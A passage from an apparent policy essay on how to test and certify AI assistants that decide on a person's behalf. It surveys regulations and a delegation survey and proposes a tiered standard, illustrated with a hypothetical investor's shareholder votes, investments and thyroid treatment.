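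The EU AI Act is stricter, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A provider must define the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. A later change counts as a substantial modification, and requires a new conformity assessment, if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A company that repurposes someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Ordinary investment advice and shareholder voting aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these rules would leave out much of what Judith's assistant does.

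In its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to document how far a system's performance generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed. NIST's newer work on standards for AI agents focuses on security, identity and whether agents from different companies can work together.

| Rules | What a new use calls for | What the tests measure |
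|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Usually a new submission | Safety and effectiveness |
| US bank guidance on models | Further analysis and a review of controls | Predictions against real outcomes |
| OCC framework for examiners | A fresh assessment of the use | Performance, permissions and human control |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A new conformity assessment | Accuracy, robustness and human oversight |
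| NIST risk framework | A record of the system's limits | Validity and reliability |

None of these rules requires anyone to measure how often a system chooses what a particular principal would choose. A delegate could predict share prices and tumour growth perfectly, pass every test in the table, and still ignore what Judith wants. Suitability rules for financial advisers come closest, because they require the adviser to ask about the client's goals, but they don't require a test of whether the advice matches what the client would choose. Regulators could adapt the banks' comparison of predictions with outcomes by treating the principal's independent decision as the outcome.

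### Which decisions people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a 2026 survey of 289 US adults, shows how much people's own limits on delegation differ between areas of life. Each person read one scenario from each area and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

| Area of life | Average answer (0 = none, 4 = all) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
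| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

People disagree strongly about how much to delegate, which the averages don't show. In personal finance, 17.0% would hand over the entire task and 18.7% none of it. In physical health, 10.4% would hand over everything. A standard that set one level of autonomy for all financial decisions would therefore frustrate many people, some because it was too high and others because it was too low.

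Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. People wanted to delegate more when they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less when they thought life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

On a five-point scale, people trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a human-AI team (3.43). One respondent wanted an AI to adjust the treatment of a health condition "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Explicit requests like this appeared in 8.8% of written answers, fewer than the paper's summary suggests, although 66.2% described an AI that would help, suggest or explain.

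The sample probably overstates enthusiasm, since every respondent had used AI and 62% had a positive attitude to it. The survey also had no separate category for voting. People in the lottery experiment couldn't reliably pick the better of their two delegates, so trust in a delegate isn't evidence that it works. Willingness to delegate can set an upper limit on what an assistant does, but the assistant still has to be tested.

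The survey also indicates that users probably won't pay for testing. The median respondent would pay $5 a month for a service in personal finance or physical health, and 30.5% of answers across all areas were zero. A test of 288 decisions would cost an estimated $1,400, which equals about 23 years of subscriptions at $5 a month.

### Test everywhere, certify once, or set tiers

The case for testing again in every domain is that Judith's investment record is consistent with many different medical preferences, and only her treatment decisions can show which ones she holds. A rule without exceptions also prevents a provider from avoiding a new test by arguing that its new product is just like its old one.

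Such a rule would make many otherwise useful delegates not worth using. Judith needs about 80 minutes a year to decide 40 votes herself. Testing the assistant on 72 old ballots would take as much time as it could save her in nearly two years, and testing it on 288 would take more than seven years' savings. The rule also doesn't define a domain. Executive pay and climate reporting could count as one domain or two, and if a regulator kept dividing domains until each was uniform, people would have to run more tests than they had decisions to make.

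Supporters of a general certificate can point to abilities that don't depend on the domain. A delegate should stay within its permissions, record its reasons, follow clear instructions and refer decisions when it has little evidence. A provider can test these abilities once and spread the cost over all its customers, which makes a general certificate by far the cheapest option for each person. It would also let people use a delegate for the many small decisions that nobody would test.

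But a certificate can't show that the delegate has learned what its principal wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove that trusting an agent with any problem requires near-perfect alignment. A narrower certificate might cover only the ability to recognise when evidence is thin. If that ability carried over to new domains, a delegate could enter them safely by referring nearly every decision to its principal at first. But an overconfident delegate, as in the family-burden example, would refer too few decisions for this to work.

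Tiered standards concentrate testing where errors matter most. A regulator would sort decisions by their stakes and by their distance from domains where the delegate has already passed a test. OCC's classification and FDA's proposed axes already cover consequences and autonomy, so distance is the main addition. The drawback is that tiers require continuing judgement, because someone has to classify each use, collect evidence about distance and resist providers who want a lower tier.

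Similar-looking options don't guarantee that a delegate's learned preferences will transfer between domains, so a provider has to test the same customers in both domains and measure how much their match rates differ. Until it has done that, the new domain should be treated as distant from the original. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, which is the only party with enough customers to do the research.

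With that condition, tiers are the best of the three options. Every delegate needs at least the general certificate, and decisions with larger stakes in unfamiliar domains also require a full test with the principal.

### Who sets the threshold

Judith knows better than anyone how much a wrong decision would harm her. A surgeon might consider slight hoarseness a minor complication, but it would matter more to Judith because she sings in a choir. She should therefore set G and L for her own decisions. She should have examples to help her, since most people have never compared the harm of a wrong vote with the value of eight minutes of their time.

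A delegate's provider shouldn't set the validation standards or grade its own tests, because it earns money when people delegate more. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get changes made. For delegates, an outside tester could hold the test decisions and the principals' answers and report only the results.

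A regulator has to set a minimum validation standard where the principal doesn't bear the whole loss, as when delegates cast biased votes for thousands of customers. It also has a reason to intervene where one error could ruin someone before she notices that she set her own threshold too low.

The standard would mainly restrict what a provider can offer or advertise as validated. Some will call it paternalistic, but it should leave Judith free to let an assistant she knows is untested cast an isolated vote of her own, since she may already vote her shares by tossing a coin.

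### What triggers a retest

A provider could borrow the change control plan from medical devices. The plan would list in advance the changes the provider expects to make to its delegates and the test that follows each one.

A new language model is the most predictable change. The provider can run it on Judith's stored test votes without taking her time. If the new model corrects 3 errors in 60 predictions but introduces 6, the match rate has fallen by 5 percentage points. The test works only if the provider has kept those votes out of the data the assistant learns from. The votes also go out of date as her views change, so she would need to replace some every year.

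Changes in the principal's circumstances or instructions can also call for a retest. After a serious illness, a bereavement, retirement or a large change in wealth, the assistant should ask about the preferences that the event might affect. It should do the same when a new instruction conflicts with an old one. Neither case requires retesting every preference. If Judith falls ill, the assistant has no obvious reason to ask again about executive pay.

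The provider should also suspend a delegate's authority when its match rate on held-back decisions drops sharply, or when many other customers' delegates make the same error. A suspended delegate can still draft decisions for approval. When a deadline leaves no time for a retest, the banks' approach to urgent use is sensible. They tighten the limits and make sure the person relying on the system knows it hasn't passed.

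### Who is liable

A delegate with a 90% match rate makes the wrong choice one time in ten even when everyone has done their job. If Judith accepted that rate, she should bear the consequences of ordinary errors, much as she would bear a loss on a suitable investment. The provider should be liable if it skipped a required test, let the delegate act in a domain where it hadn't passed the test, changed the model without retesting it or misreported the results. Advisers and doctors should keep their existing duties, since a recommendation from a patient's delegate doesn't make bad treatment acceptable.

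Current law divides the losses less neatly. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an automated program can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Judith might therefore have to honour an unwanted purchase and then try to recover the money from her provider. In the EU, new product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product. They cover injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses, so they couldn't help someone left with the wrong portfolio.

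Insurance may not cover the difference. According to a Gallagher Re and MIT report cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and standard policies left significant gaps. The growth rate is so high partly because there must have been very few such cases in 2021.

Proving the error would be harder than in most product cases because Judith would have to show that she would have chosen differently, and almost anyone would say that after a share had collapsed. The assistant should save its choice, its evidence and its estimate of how likely the choice is to match hers before the outcome is known. Her decisions from the same period that were held back from the assistant would then be better evidence of her preferences than anything she said afterwards.

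### A draft standard

Every delegate would first need the general certificate. Its provider would also have to measure whether its delegates tend to err in the same direction. The delegate's authority would then depend on two questions.

The first column of the table sorts decisions by their break-even match rate. A new domain counts as close if customers tested in both domains had match rates that typically differed by no more than 5 percentage points between the two. With a typical difference of 5 points, a record of success in the old domain is worth about 74 test decisions in the new one.

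| Stakes | Close to a tested domain | Distant, or not yet compared |
|---|---|---|
| Low: break-even rate of 80% or less | Acts at once, and the principal reviews a sample | Acts after passing tests with other customers and 20 decisions by the principal |
| Medium: break-even rate between 80% and 95% | Acts after passing tests with other customers and 20 decisions by the principal | Acts after a full test with the principal |
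| High: break-even rate above 95%, or a risk of severe and lasting harm | Recommends, and the principal approves each decision | Gathers facts and questions but makes no recommendation |

A test of 20 decisions can reveal that a delegate has badly misunderstood its principal, but it is too small to measure the match rate precisely. If passing requires at least 15 matches, a delegate with a true match rate of 91% would fail less than 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 60% would fail 87% of the time.

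A full test has to distinguish delegates just above the break-even rate from those at it. A sequential test that distinguishes 90% from 80% takes about 75 decisions on average when the delegate's true match rate is 90%. Distinguishing 95% from 90% takes about 160. Many people will be reluctant to test that many, which is reasonable for decisions of that importance. Until they finish the test, the delegate can draft decisions for them to approve, and each decision they make before seeing the draft can count towards the total.

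The cut-offs of 80%, 95% and 5 points are judgements, and a regulator with better data should change them. Principals could always demand stricter tests, but they could choose looser ones only for low-stakes decisions that affect nobody else.

### The draft standard applied to Judith

| Decision | Stakes | Distance | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving small sums between funds | Low | Tested domain | Act, while Judith reviews a sample |
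| Investing the money from her house | High | Close, if other customers were consistent between small and large sums | Recommend, while Judith approves each purchase |
| Shareholder votes | Low | Distant | Act after 20 test votes, on the kinds of proposal it has passed |
| Surgery or monitoring | High | Distant | Gather facts and questions |

The votes have a break-even rate of exactly 80%, so they barely count as low-stakes. The provider would first have to show that its delegates reach that rate with other customers on the kinds of vote they cast themselves. Judith would then vote on 20 old ballots of those kinds, taking about 40 minutes. If the assistant passes, it can cast the 22 votes settled by her principles and her answers about pay, saving her about 44 minutes a year. The other 18, including all four on climate reporting, still go to her. She could later extend its authority to climate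 reporting by answering questions about that topic and testing the assistant on another 20 ballots.

The money from her house gets a stricter rule than her ordinary investments, even though the funds are the same. A single misjudgement could affect most of what she owns, and selling a bad fund wouldn't recover what it had already lost. She has few purchases to approve, so the extra protection takes little of her time.

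For the thyroid decision, the assistant could only help Judith prepare. The draft has no test that would let it do more, because she will never make enough real treatment decisions to support a rate above 95%, and because she can decide for herself.

If the patient were unconscious, the assistant would show her statements, with their dates, to whoever had to decide for her. The draft should make an exception for patients who have nobody to speak for them. Doctors would otherwise have to guess, so a prediction could be useful well below the 95% threshold. The provider would have to show, using other patients' choices, that its predictions were more accurate than the doctors' guesses and no more likely to be gravely wrong. The doctors would also need to see the evidence behind each prediction.
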